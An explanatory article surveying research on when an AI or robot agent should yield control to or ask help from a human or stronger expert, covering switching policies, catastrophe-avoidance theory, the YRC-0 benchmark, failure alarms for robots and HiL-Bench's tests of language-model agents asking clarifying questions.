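Wang and colleagues therefore estimate how much each pair of tasks delays the other and choose actions accordingly. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, their method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. It relies on known probabilities of finding an answer, which a deployed agent would have to estimate or learn. The model also leaves out the last step of H(5)A, since an agent whose search fails can't guess and must wait for the person, however long that takes.

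## How can a team learn from experience who should act?

Wang and colleagues gave their method the probability that each agent would find its own answer. A team that starts without such figures has to learn them by letting different agents act and recording what happens. It can experiment more freely if it can recover from a bad choice. A team of coding models that gives a bug to the wrong model can restore the old files and let another try, but if the wrong driver takes a bend, the car may crash before another can take over.

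### Choosing the agent, then the action

Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, studied the recoverable case. In their model, a switching policy (their term for a coordination policy) observes the current state and which agent acted last, and picks the agent that acts next. That agent chooses an action by its own fixed policy, and the action leads to a new state. The total cost is the sum, over all steps, of

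cost in the environment + cost of giving this agent control + cost of switching to it.

In the driving example, the penalty is 2 for each step on grass, 0.2 for each step of human control and 0.1 for each switch. A step on grass in which the person has just taken over therefore has a total penalty of 2.3. The switching policy has to depend on who acted last, because choosing an agent adds 0.1 to the penalty if a different agent acted last.

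A general-purpose learning algorithm could treat the decision about who drives as an ordinary Markov decision process with two actions, "let the machine drive" and "let the person drive". It would learn how likely each choice is to lead to each next state. But those probabilities depend on both what the driver tends to do and what happens on the road as a result, so the algorithm would have to relearn them from scratch for every new driver.

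Balazadeh and colleagues separate how agents act from what their actions do, using what they call a two-layer Markov decision process. The first layer runs from the choice of agent to that agent's action, and the second from the action to the next state. When agents share the driving of a car, for example, steering left has the same effect whoever does it, so data from every driver helps to estimate the second layer.

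An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (2020), included the case in which the human's policy is known. The published version covers teams of any number of agents, human or machine, and doesn't require knowing their policies.

### Learning by optimism

Their algorithm, UCRL2-MC, divides experience into episodes of fixed length and repeats four steps:

1. From the record of earlier episodes, it computes how often each agent took each action in each state, and how often each action led to each next state.
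2. It puts a confidence range around every estimate. Four times as much data roughly halves the range.
3. Within these ranges, it picks the probabilities that would make the total cost lowest. Working backwards from the last step of the episode, it then finds the best agent for every state and every previous holder of control.
4. The team follows this plan for one episode, and the algorithm adds the results to the record.

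Suppose a driver in a certain state has steered left 60% of the time, gone straight 30% and steered right 10%. Going straight is the best action there and steering left is the worst. If the range allows a total change of 0.2 in these probabilities, the third step moves 0.1 from "left" to "straight". If there is no record of the driver's actions in that state, the range is so wide that the algorithm plans as if the driver would always go straight.

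This optimism makes the team try agents it knows little about. If such an agent turns out to be good, the team has found a better plan. Otherwise, the new data narrows the range and the algorithm stops choosing that agent.

### What one team gains, and what many teams gain

Regret here is how much more the team has paid, in total, than it would have paid under the best switching policy for the same agents. Balazadeh and colleagues proved that with high probability the regret of UCRL2-MC grows no faster than

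*L* × √(*A* × *S* × *D* × *T*) + *L* × *S* × √(*A* × *T*),

leaving out constants and logarithms. *L* is the number of steps in an episode, *T* the total number of steps, and *S*, *A* and *D* are the numbers of states, actions and agents. The first term is the price of learning how the agents behave, and the second is the price of learning how the world responds. Both grow with the square root of *T*, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

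The corresponding bound for UCRL2, a well-known general-purpose algorithm, is *L* × *S* × √(*D* × *T*). For a single team, UCRL2's bound is usually no worse, and it is better if there are more actions than agents. UCRL2 does not need to learn which action an agent will take, because it directly learns which states each choice of agent leads to.

The separation is useful when several teams work in the same kind of world. A car manufacturer, for example, could collect data from many drivers and learn a different switching policy for each. Each team still has to learn about its own agents, but they can all share what they learn about the road. With *N* teams, the second term falls to 1/√*N* of its size for each team. UCRL2 can't share data this way, because its estimates are specific to each driver.

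The driving simulations had about 1,875 states, three actions and two agents per team. With these figures, the bounds compare as follows:

| Teams sharing data | UCRL2-MC bound per team, relative to UCRL2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 126% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 100 | 16% |

These are worst-case limits without their constants, so they indicate the direction of the effect better than its size.

### Simulated drivers

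The simulated road had three lanes, and each cell was clear road, grass, a stone or another car, with penalties of 0, 2, 4 and 10 respectively. Cars filled none of the cells at the lowest traffic level, 10% in light traffic and 20% in heavy traffic. An episode lasted ten steps. Balazadeh and colleagues had trained the machine driver on roads without cars, where it was nearly optimal. The "human" was a program that estimated the penalties of the three cells ahead, with random error, and steered towards the one with the lowest estimate. With this much error, it would often mistake grass for road but almost never a car for road. It therefore drove better than the machine in traffic but worse on empty roads.

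After about 3,000 episodes, the algorithm had learned to let the machine drive in low traffic and to switch to the simulated human as traffic increased. When human control and switching carried no penalty, it switched to the human more often in heavy traffic. Over 20,000 episodes, its regret levelled off at about the same rate as UCRL2's. The regret of either driver alone kept growing steadily, because the same driver repeats the same mistakes in every episode.

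With ten teams, each with a human of different accuracy, UCRL2-MC had clearly lower regret than UCRL2 over 5,000 episodes. It also had clearly lower regret in RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer has to move against a current, with 3 to 10 teams and with 100. For a single team, UCRL2-MC did better relative to UCRL2 as Balazadeh and colleagues added agents and worse as they added actions, as the formulas predict.

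No real person drove in any of these simulations, and only the team's own car moved. The model also leaves out differences in reaction time, which matter when a person has to take over suddenly. It can account for people driving worse just after a takeover if the algorithm keeps separate records for those steps. But it still treats each agent's behaviour as fixed, so the old records would be misleading if an agent improved with practice.

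### Why control tends to stay where it is

Suppose an expert would score 1 point more than a novice in the first step of a task, 0.5 points less in the second, and 1 point more in the third. Each switch of control subtracts 0.5 points from the team's score, and the novice starts in control.

| Who acts in steps 1, 2 and 3 | Gain over the novice alone | Cost of switching | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
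| Novice, novice, novice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Novice, novice, expert | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert, novice, expert | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert, expert, expert | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Choosing the better agent at every step gives the largest gain before switching costs, but only 0.5 after them. Switching once gives 1.0 after costs, even though it leaves the worse agent in control for the second step. Returning control for that step would add 0.5 but require two extra switches, which together cost 1.0. Switching back and forth would be the best plan only if each switch cost less than 0.25.

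If the novice had kept control in the first step, it should keep control in the second and yield only in the third. The best agent for the second step is therefore whichever already has control. The policy would seem inconsistent to an observer who saw the state of the task but not who had acted last.

However, a switching cost doesn't always make yielding rarer. If the switching cost is 0.5 and an expert is better by 0.1 a step, switching to the expert isn't worthwhile for a single step. But if the advantage lasts for 20 steps, it totals 2, which is four times the switching cost. A rule that compares the two agents one step at a time would never yield in this case. UCRL2-MC can find such switches because it plans for the rest of the episode.

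### Taking control at once and giving it up slowly

A designer can also build this persistence into a fixed rule. In RouteRLT, the robot system from *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene*, a small neural network regularly selects the controller that should act, based on recent camera images and the instruction. If the generalist is in control and the network selects a specialist, the specialist takes over immediately. A specialist gives up control only after the network selects a different controller several times in a row.

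On the physical robot, the network produced a reading every five control steps. A specialist had to give up control once the network had selected a different controller in three readings in a row, so one mistaken reading couldn't interrupt a delicate movement. After a specialist had held control for 30 steps, a single reading in favour of another controller was enough to end its turn. The paper credits the separate conditions for entry and exit to LazyDAgger, an earlier method for reducing switches between a robot and its supervisor.

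Handovers in such a robot raise another problem because each controller plans a series of movements at once. The generalist carried out 35 at a time and each specialist 10. If control changes in the middle of a series, the remaining movements come from the previous controller's plan, which was based on an old camera image. RouteRLT discards them and has the new controller make a new plan from the current image.

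This choice had a large effect in simulation. Over 130 episodes of picking up objects and placing them in a basket, the generalist alone succeeded in 110 and RouteRLT in 119. When the researchers made each handover wait until the current series had finished, successes fell to 112, which removed most of the specialist's benefit. A hand-written rule that triggered interventions based on the exact positions of objects did little better, with 113 successes.

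A physical robot had to pick up a connector and insert it into a port with 1 mm of clearance. RouteRLT succeeded in 23 of 35 attempts and the generalist alone in 3. Most of this difference may come from the specialists' extra training, since the researchers didn't test the same specialists with a different switching rule. They also didn't test the asymmetric entry and exit rule on its own, so its contribution is unknown.

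Interventions also did harm. In 2,357 simulated episodes with altered objects, lighting and other conditions, RouteRLT completed 226 tasks that the generalist had failed, but failed 137 that the generalist had completed. It brought little or no improvement with four other generalists, most of which already succeeded almost every time.

Unlike UCRL2-MC, RouteRLT learns who should act from recorded attempts whose phases the researchers labelled. Its network learns to reproduce those labels, which avoids trying out bad handovers. However, the robot can't discover that a specialist would be useful in a phase the researchers didn't assign to that specialist.

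### When one mistake is final

UCRL2-MC optimistically assumes that untried agents will perform well, which is acceptable because every episode starts afresh. In its driving simulations, a collision adds a penalty of 10 and the car drives on. If there were no recovering from a collision, the algorithm would be dangerous.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) is about an agent that has only one attempt. "Catastrophe" here means any harm that can't be repaired, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error. At each step, the agent observes its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who serves as the expert. If it asks, it takes the mentor's action, in effect yielding control for one step.

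The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

Learning theory usually aims for average regret to shrink to zero, but this goal is too weak when a mistake can be catastrophic. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps errs 1% of the time. If each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has only a 37% chance of avoiding one over all 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows. They also require the share of steps in which the agent asks for help to approach zero, which rules out the trivial solution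 of always asking.

### Why a mentor is not enough

No algorithm can meet both requirements in general, even with a mentor who never errs. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help in the others. There are more sections than the agent can ask about, so it has to guess in most of them.

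Suppose an agent takes a million steps, divided into 10,000 sections of 100 steps, and can ask 1,000 questions. It then guesses in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them, which amounts to about 450,000 wrong actions. Even if each has an average chance of only 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 0.001%.

The positive result therefore needs two further assumptions. The first, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Using the mentor's answer from situation *x*′ in situation *x* changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′, where *L* is a constant (not the episode length above). On an X-ray, for example, a 3.1 mm spot probably needs the same response as a 3 mm one. This assumption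 alone doesn't help, because the sections in the proof already satisfy it.

The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough that it could be learned if mistakes were harmless. One example is the class of rules with a single cut-off, such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than a certain distance". For classes like this, the main theorem also requires some randomness in the situations. Otherwise an adversary could keep placing obstacles at distances where the agent was still unsure whether to brake.

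### Asking in unfamiliar situations

The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following. It asks the mentor for an action at random times and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the mentor's answer. At every step, it draws a policy at random, favouring those with higher weights, and looks up the action that policy recommends. It then looks through the past situations where it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. If the most similar of these is still too different from the current situation, the algorithm asks the mentor again. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

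The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity check limits how dangerous each one can be, since the agent only takes actions that the mentor chose in similar situations. The total added risk is at most the product of these two limits. It shrinks as the planned number of steps grows, provided the algorithm tightens its standard of familiarity fast enough.

The two methods therefore respond to uncertainty in opposite ways. UCRL2-MC lets an agent with a short record act to find out how good it is, whereas this algorithm takes control away from the novice where its record is short. Letting the agent act is sensible if the worst outcome is a lost episode, and taking control away is sensible if the worst outcome is the end of the task.

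### From avoiding disaster to doing well

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to Markov decision processes in which the agent must also earn reward, some moves cannot be undone, and nobody resets the agent.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and nothing indicates which is which. Some earlier definitions of regret compare the agent with a better policy only from the states that the agent has reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell has no regret, because no action there would help. They instead compare the agent with the mentor when both start from the same state and run separately, so the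 agent's regret grows with every step in Hell.

Regret in this sense has two parts. The agent may reach worse states than the mentor would have, and it may choose worse actions in the states it does reach. The earlier guarantee bounds both. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. One can therefore choose a payoff that represents the probability of moving into any given set of states, so the agent ends up in good and bad states about as often as the mentor. The regret in reward is at most *T* + 1 times the bound on total added risk, where *T* is the number of steps. Since that bound goes to zero as *T* grows, so does the average regret per step.

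With the new algorithm, when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation, it asks the mentor, yields control and takes the mentor's action. It also asks at random in familiar situations, but then it keeps control, carries out its own choice and uses the answer only to learn.

Risk and questions decline at a rate that depends on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The algorithm asks at random with probability *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)) and treats a situation as familiar if it lies within a distance of *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)) of a suitable earlier one. With one dimension and a million steps, it asks at random in about 3% of steps. If every constant in the bounds is 1, it makes a few hundred mistakes, each with an added risk of at most 0.001, for a total of about 0.36, which is far too high for a car. With a trillion steps, it asks at random in 0.1% of steps and the total added risk falls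 to about 0.02.

With ten dimensions, the agent spends 53% of a million steps on random questions alone, and still 28% of a trillion steps. A camera image has far more dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely useful when *n* is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with existing data so that it wouldn't have to ask about every kind of situation.

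Plaut and colleagues found only two earlier guarantees on reward for an agent with outside help in such processes, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, both from 2019. Both assume a finite number of states, so that the agent can eventually ask about each one. Kosoy's agent can also surpass its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues is only relative to the mentor, so an agent that crashes the car has no regret if the mentor would have crashed it too.

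The theory also requires the agent to measure exactly how far a situation is from earlier ones, but reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem. If the agent mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it will act when it should have asked, and under this theory a single such error can be irreversible.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, took a more practical approach to a milder problem, in which the agent can learn from some of its own mistakes because a person can repair them. For example, a robot arm that has pushed an object off the table can't get it back, but a person can. Their agent learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks a person to intervene only when necessary.

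In the models of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor answers every question immediately, whereas the users of Electric Elves often took many minutes. An agent that encounters an unfamiliar situation while its mentor is unavailable has no safe choice unless it can stop and wait, which a moving car may not be able to do. Both UCRL2-MC and the mentor algorithms also need the expert to be available while they learn, but a novice may have to learn when to yield before it has worked with its expert.

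## Can an agent learn when to yield before it has met the expert?

A company might train a warehouse robot in a test hall until it does every task well, then send it to a customer whose shelves and boxes are different. A human operator or a stronger model can take over there, but neither took part in the training, because the robot needed no help in the test hall. The robot still needs a rule, as soon as it arrives, for when to yield. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem YRC-0, the hardest version of a more general problem called YRC, short for "yield and request control".

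### Two agents with one body

In YRC, a novice and an expert take turns controlling one body, such as a robot or a video game character. At every step, the coordination policy picks which agent's action the body carries out. The policy observes the novice's internal computations, such as the probability the novice gives to each possible action, but not the expert's.

Danesh and colleagues point out that in similar work on asking for help, the novice can only yield control. In YRC, the coordination policy also decides when the expert's turn ends. This decision can be difficult because the expert may have taken the body somewhere the novice would never have reached alone. If an expert steers a game character across a gap that the novice always failed to cross, everything beyond the gap is new to the novice. The expert's help is therefore a source of distribution shift, in addition to any change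 in the tasks.

### What help costs

Let R̄ be the average reward per step that the expert earns on the new tasks, which is its average total reward per episode divided by the average number of steps. In a step where the expert acts, the coordination policy receives

*r* = *R*(*s*, *a*) − α × R̄

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the task's reward for action *a* in state *s*, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. If the novice acts, the policy receives the full task reward. The formula has no penalty for switching between the novice and the expert, though the duo-ai software can add one.

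Tying the query cost to R̄ makes α easy to interpret. A novice that leaves the whole task to the expert ends up with about zero reward at α = 1, because the query costs cancel the expert's reward, and with half of that reward at α = 0.5.

Users value an expert's time differently, so Danesh and colleagues test each method at several values of α. They plot the average reward after costs against α and score the method by the area under this curve. Suppose the expert earns 8 points in an episode of 40 steps, so R̄ is 0.2, and the novice alone earns 3. A selective policy lets the expert act in 10 of the 40 steps and earns 7 before costs.

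| Policy | Reward at α = 0.25 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 1 | Area for α from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4 |
| Never yield | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Yield in 10 steps | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6 |

Always yielding has a larger area under the curve than never yielding, but it is worse when α is above 0.625. The area is useful for comparing methods in general, but the curve's value at a specific α is more useful to someone who knows their α.

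### Why ordinary testing fails

In YRC-0, the developer has only the novice and its training tasks. The expert and the new tasks are unavailable until the novice is deployed. The new tasks have the same possible states, actions and rewards as the training tasks, but they may start differently, and the same action may have different effects.

A developer would normally choose among candidate rules by trying each on spare tasks. Here the only spare tasks resemble the training tasks, which the novice already does well. Yielding on them incurs a penalty and gains almost nothing, so the test would favour never yielding, which is the wrong rule for the warehouse.

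*Learning When to Stop* (2026) assumes the learner also has recordings of the situations an expert passed through in the new environment, but not of the actions the expert took. For example, a trading program might see public prices but not what the best traders bought and sold. From these recordings, the program learns to stop where its training doesn't support a confident choice. It should rarely stop in its original environment, and whenever it acts in the new one, it should do as well as the expert. YRC-0 provides no recordings, so no comparable guarantee is available.

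### Rehearsing with stand-ins

Danesh and colleagues get around the missing expert by rehearsing with substitutes. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a weaker copy of the novice with the same algorithm but much less practice. For the grid worlds and video games, they halved the number of training rounds. For the robot-arm tasks, they used a copy that had learned from 10 demonstrations instead of 100.
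2. Put the weak copy in the novice's place and the real novice in the expert's place, and give them the training tasks. The real novice can play the expert because it has mastered these tasks.
3. Let each candidate rule divide control between the two, and calculate its score after costs.
4. Keep the rule with the best score and use it, unchanged, with the real novice and the real expert on the new tasks.

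| | In rehearsal | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Training tasks | New tasks |
| Novice | Under-trained copy | Real novice |
| Expert | Real novice | Real expert |

Ideally, the copy would do as badly on the training tasks as the real novice does on the new ones. If the novice averages 10 points in training and 4 on the new tasks, the copy should average 4 in training. An exact match for every environment would have taken too much computation, so Danesh and colleagues accepted any copy that scored at most half of what the real novice scored in training and at most five times what the real novice scored on the new tasks. In this example, copies that average 5 and 0.5 would both pass. A copy that is far too weak makes help look more valuable than it will be, so the rehearsal favours rules that yield too often.

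These limits also require the developer to know roughly how well the novice does on the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues consider this a minimal assumption. They left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable copy, and noted that the rehearsal predicted performance poorly in many of those. Their results therefore come from cases where the rehearsal resembled the real situation reasonably well.

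The copy also fails because it has had too little practice, whereas the well-trained real novice fails because the world has changed since its training. The copy may therefore be unsure about most of its choices, while the real novice can be confident and wrong. A rule such as "yield when confidence is below 0.6" could then work well for the copy but hardly ever make the real novice yield.

### Signals for yielding

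Among the candidate rules, confidence rules use the scores that the novice's neural network gives to the possible actions, or the probabilities derived from those scores. If three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the novice's confidence could be the highest probability, 0.5, or the margin between the top two, 0.2. The other three measures are the highest raw score, the entropy (how evenly the probability is spread) and a sum over all the raw scores. The novice yields when its confidence is below a cut-off. Danesh and colleagues took the possible cut-offs from every tenth percentile of the copy's confidence in the training tasks, and used the rehearsal to choose one.

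A detector of unfamiliar input tests whether the situation resembles the training data, regardless of which action the novice chooses. The detector uses Deep SVDD, in which a neural network learns to place familiar inputs close to a central point. The further a new input lands from that point, the more unfamiliar it is. The detector can receive the raw observation, the novice's internal features, its action probabilities or any combination of these, which makes seven versions.

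Random asking ignores the situation altogether. At each step the novice yields with a fixed probability, which the rehearsal chooses.

To find out how much better a rule could be, Danesh and colleagues also trained coordination policies directly on the new tasks with the real expert. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a neural network in small steps. Training this way breaks the conditions of YRC-0, so the result serves only as a ceiling. The ceiling is an estimate because PPO isn't guaranteed to find the best possible policy. duo-ai's *Skyline* explains that people wouldn't make a better standard because an AI agent may perceive a situation quite differently from a person, so a person can't easily tell when the agent needs help.

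| Kind of method | What makes the novice yield | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Always, never, or a fair coin toss at every step | 3 |
| Random asking | A weighted coin toss | 1 |
| Confidence | Low confidence in its own action | 5 |
| Unfamiliar input | A large distance from the training data | 7 |
| Ceiling | A network trained with the real expert on the new tasks | 7 |

### What the benchmark found

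In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Danesh and colleagues tested these 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, with programs as the experts. With six values of α, that makes 2,622 combinations, which fits their total of more than 2,600 policies. Three environments were grid worlds, eleven were video games and five were robot-arm tasks. The new tasks were harder or less familiar than the training tasks. In one grid world, for example, the novice learned to find a key and open a door on a 5 × 5 grid, then had to do the same on an 8 × 8 grid. The games went from easy to hard levels, and the robot-arm tasks introduced new shapes and colours.

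No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Confidence-based rules did significantly better than the detector of unfamiliar input in 10 environments.

Methods tuned by rehearsal came first in 14 environments, which Danesh and colleagues take as evidence that rehearsal works. But 13 of the 16 methods were tuned and only three were fixed rules, so the tuned methods would have won about 15 times if each winner had been drawn at random. In a more informative test, Danesh and colleagues chose again among the same candidate rules, this time by their true performance with the real expert on the new tasks. In most environments, the chosen rule was hardly any better than the one picked by rehearsal. The main exceptions were two of the video games, *bossfight* and *coinrun*. So rehearsal usually picked a rule about as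 good as the best candidate.

The candidates were a bigger problem. When Danesh and colleagues replaced them with policies from the ceiling's training, still choosing by rehearsal, performance rose substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that a single cut-off on a single score is too simple a rule, and that future methods should search a richer set of policies.

The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the ceiling policies could represent more complicated rules and had also practised on the new tasks with the real expert. Better input can't be the whole explanation, though. When the robot arm packed pairs of objects into boxes, a ceiling policy that received only the novice's action probabilities scored 0.83, while the best confidence rule, which relies on the same kind of information, scored 0.73. The ceiling policy therefore made better use of its input, but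 this may be due more to the practice than to the more complicated rule.

Simple rules came close to the ceiling in the key-and-door grid, a grid with deadly lava, and a climbing game. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the novice's uncertainty is a good warning in the lava grid because the lava separates safe moves from dangerous ones so sharply. But on the robot-arm tasks, even the worst ceiling policy beat every other method.

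Most ceiling policies also did better when they received the raw observation. In 15 environments, adding it to the novice's internal features or outputs improved on using those alone. A novice trained only to act by itself may not learn to keep information about when it will need help.

### Why low confidence doesn't mean the expert would help

Confidence is a popular signal because it is easy to use. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that a cut-off on confidence requires no retraining of the models. But the rule for a single yield compares the novice's chance of success with the expert's, and the novice's confidence estimates only the first.

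Suppose the warehouse robot is equally unsure about handling a stack of unfamiliar boxes and opening a faulty door, and would fail half the time at each. The expert can always handle the boxes, but the door jams half the time no matter who tries to open it. Yielding raises the chance of success from 50% to 100% for the boxes and doesn't change it for the door, but a rule based on the robot's confidence would yield in both cases or in neither.

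For classifiers, *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) estimates the right quantity, which is the probability that the small model is wrong and the large one is right. It trains a separate model to recognise these cases from signals in both models. This training requires examples that the large model has already answered, which YRC-0 does not allow.

*Gatekeeper* (2025) uses signals only from the small model, which it trains to be confident when right and to spread its probability evenly when wrong. It assumes that the small model also makes every mistake the large model makes. Under that assumption, passing a case on never replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, but it is wasted when both models get the case wrong.

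Tasks with many steps add another difficulty, since confidence in an action does not measure how much the action matters. A robot that can go left or right around a pillar may give each direction a probability of 0.5. It is very unsure by any measure of confidence, yet both routes are fine and the expert would add nothing. The same robot may be almost certain about a turn that leads it to the wrong shelf.

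### Asking too late

An earlier study by the same group, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), shows this kind of misplaced certainty in CoinRun, a game in which a character has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the novice could succeed by heading right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the novice often jumped over it and kept going. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that happens to coincide with the intended one during training. The expert was a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places.

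Using any of the five confidence measures to decide when to ask for help worked better than leaving the novice on its own, even when it asked very rarely. But the novice mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. It was confident while it made the mistake, and became unsure only when the level didn't end as expected.

Trinh and colleagues then tried the Deep SVDD detector, which could in principle detect a coin in an unusual place. With raw images, it barely beat the confidence rules, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels. It did better with the novice's internal features, but asking at random still worked about as well, and significantly better than the confidence rules.

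They suspect that random asking worked because it spread help over the whole level, so some of it came before the mistake. If the novice takes ten steps to reach the coin and asks with probability 0.2 at each, the expert has an 89% chance of acting at least once. One step of help may not be enough, but if the novice has already passed the coin, help at the wall always comes too late.

Much better rules were possible. Trinh and colleagues trained two ceiling policies on the new levels, one that saw the image and one that saw only the novice's internal features. Both easily beat all the other methods, and even did better than the expert playing alone. Their behaviour was very different, though:

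| What the ceiling policy sees | Asks when the coin is in view | Asks when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Novice's internal features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The policy that saw the image consistently asked when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The other policy tended to ask near ledges, where it needed to know whether to jump. Coins were often on ledges, so this was a good strategy even without information about coins.

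Trinh and colleagues infer that the novice's internal features don't represent the coin. If so, no rule based only on those features could detect that the coin had moved. The evidence is indirect, because a policy can also fail to use information that is available to it. Still, a missing representation would explain why their detector based on internal features made requests throughout the level that were unrelated to the coin.

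### Handing a robot to a language-model agent

Recent work on robots has looked for signs of failure instead of unfamiliarity. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EQC*, argue that a robot may cope well with a new scene, in which case a takeover only disrupts it, and that it may fail in a familiar scene because an object slips. Their system, EqC, derives an alarm from how the robot generates its movements.

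The controller starts with random movements and refines them in several steps, each of which should increase a learned quantity called energy. From demonstrations, it has learned how much energy there should still be to gain at each stage of the refinement. The alarm score is

average of |actual energy still to be gained − expected energy still to be gained|,

after adjusting for the total distance between the random movements and the final ones. Suppose the expected values at three steps are 3.6, 2.0 and 0.8, and the actual values are 4.0, 2.3 and 0.9. The differences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so the score is about 0.27. On the physical robot, the alarm went off if the score was above 0.2 for three new plans in a row. The robot made a new plan after every 16 movements, or about once a second, so a single odd reading couldn't trigger a handover.

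The score doesn't depend on the expert, and Zhang and colleagues set the threshold without one. They chose it from 40 recorded attempts at inserting a flower into a vase and folding a towel, half of which failed, and kept it for other tasks. This is close to YRC-0, although the robot's controller trained on demonstrations of each new task.

In simulation, the alarm caught 77.9% of failed attempts and went off in 8.5% of successful ones. Diff-DAgger, an earlier method that measures how well the controller can reconstruct its own planned movements, caught 61.3% and went off in 10.2%. When a failed attempt was paired with a successful one, the failed attempt had the higher EqC score in about 92% of pairs, compared with 84% for Diff-DAgger's score.

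Zhang and colleagues then let a language-model agent act as the expert. After 18 demonstrations, a two-armed robot folded a garment successfully in 30% of attempts. When the alarm went off, the robot stopped and its controller yielded to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which finished the half-folded garment. The controller neither requested nor regained control during that attempt.

Astra needed a lot of preparation. It studied the same 18 demonstrations, wrote a program to control the robot, and practised on the real robot until it could fold a garment almost every time. It then practised taking over after alarms, because a half-folded garment needs different movements from a flat one. In each later takeover, it adapted its program to the situation and ran it, so it didn't have to consult the language model about every movement. A garment stays still while the agent prepares, but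 a car in a bend would keep moving.

The researchers recorded six of these takeovers and retrained the robot's controller on them together with the original demonstrations. The robot then folded the garment without help in all 20 test attempts. The improvement is striking, but it comes from a single run, and a controller with a true success rate of 86% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. When human operators supplied the six recoveries instead, from the same starting point, the controller succeeded in only 45% of attempts. A program may produce more consistent demonstrations than people, but one run with each kind of expert isn't enough to show this.

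In a better-controlled comparison, the timing of handovers affected how well the retrained controller performed. When skilled operators watched the robot and took over whenever they expected it to fail, the controller retrained on 12 recoveries succeeded in 55% of garment-folding attempts, averaged over three runs. When the alarm triggered the takeovers instead, the average was 98% with the same controller and number of recoveries. With the Diff-DAgger signal on this controller, it was 82%. This fits the argument against using people as the standard for when an AI agent needs help, although the comparison measures how much the controller learned from the recoveries and doesn't directly test whether each takeover was necessary.

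EqC's alarm can still miss the kind of failure seen in CoinRun. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong but internally consistent movement can have a low score, so a robot that smoothly folds the wrong garment might never trigger the alarm. The alarm also doesn't estimate whether the expert would do better. That did little harm here because Astra had practised until it almost always succeeded, but with a less reliable expert, the robot could stop and hand the task to an agent no more able to finish it.

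## Do language-model agents ask for help at the right moments?

A language-model agent that lacks a piece of information can be in a simpler position than a robot that is about to fail. If someone else has the information, the agent can ask for it and then continue without giving up control. It still faces much the same choice as a novice that might yield, because it must either go on alone and risk a mistake or take up someone's time.

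In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) tested whether agents ask for help at the right moments by removing information from tasks that strong models could otherwise do.

### Gaps that an agent can't close alone

Half of the 300 tasks are programming tasks. In the other half, the agent answers a question by writing a database query. Trained annotators put three to five gaps into each task. In 42% of the gaps, information is missing, such as the definition of "quick" in a question about the number of "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

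Annotators could remove information from a task only if it was hard to guess and appeared nowhere in the agent's files or database. This ruled out common settings such as "three retries", which an experienced programmer would try anyway. Human auditors reviewed every task, and each task was then tested with models. To pass, a task had to be solved no more than 5% of the time when the models couldn't ask for help, and about 90% of the time by at least one model when all the missing information was supplied.

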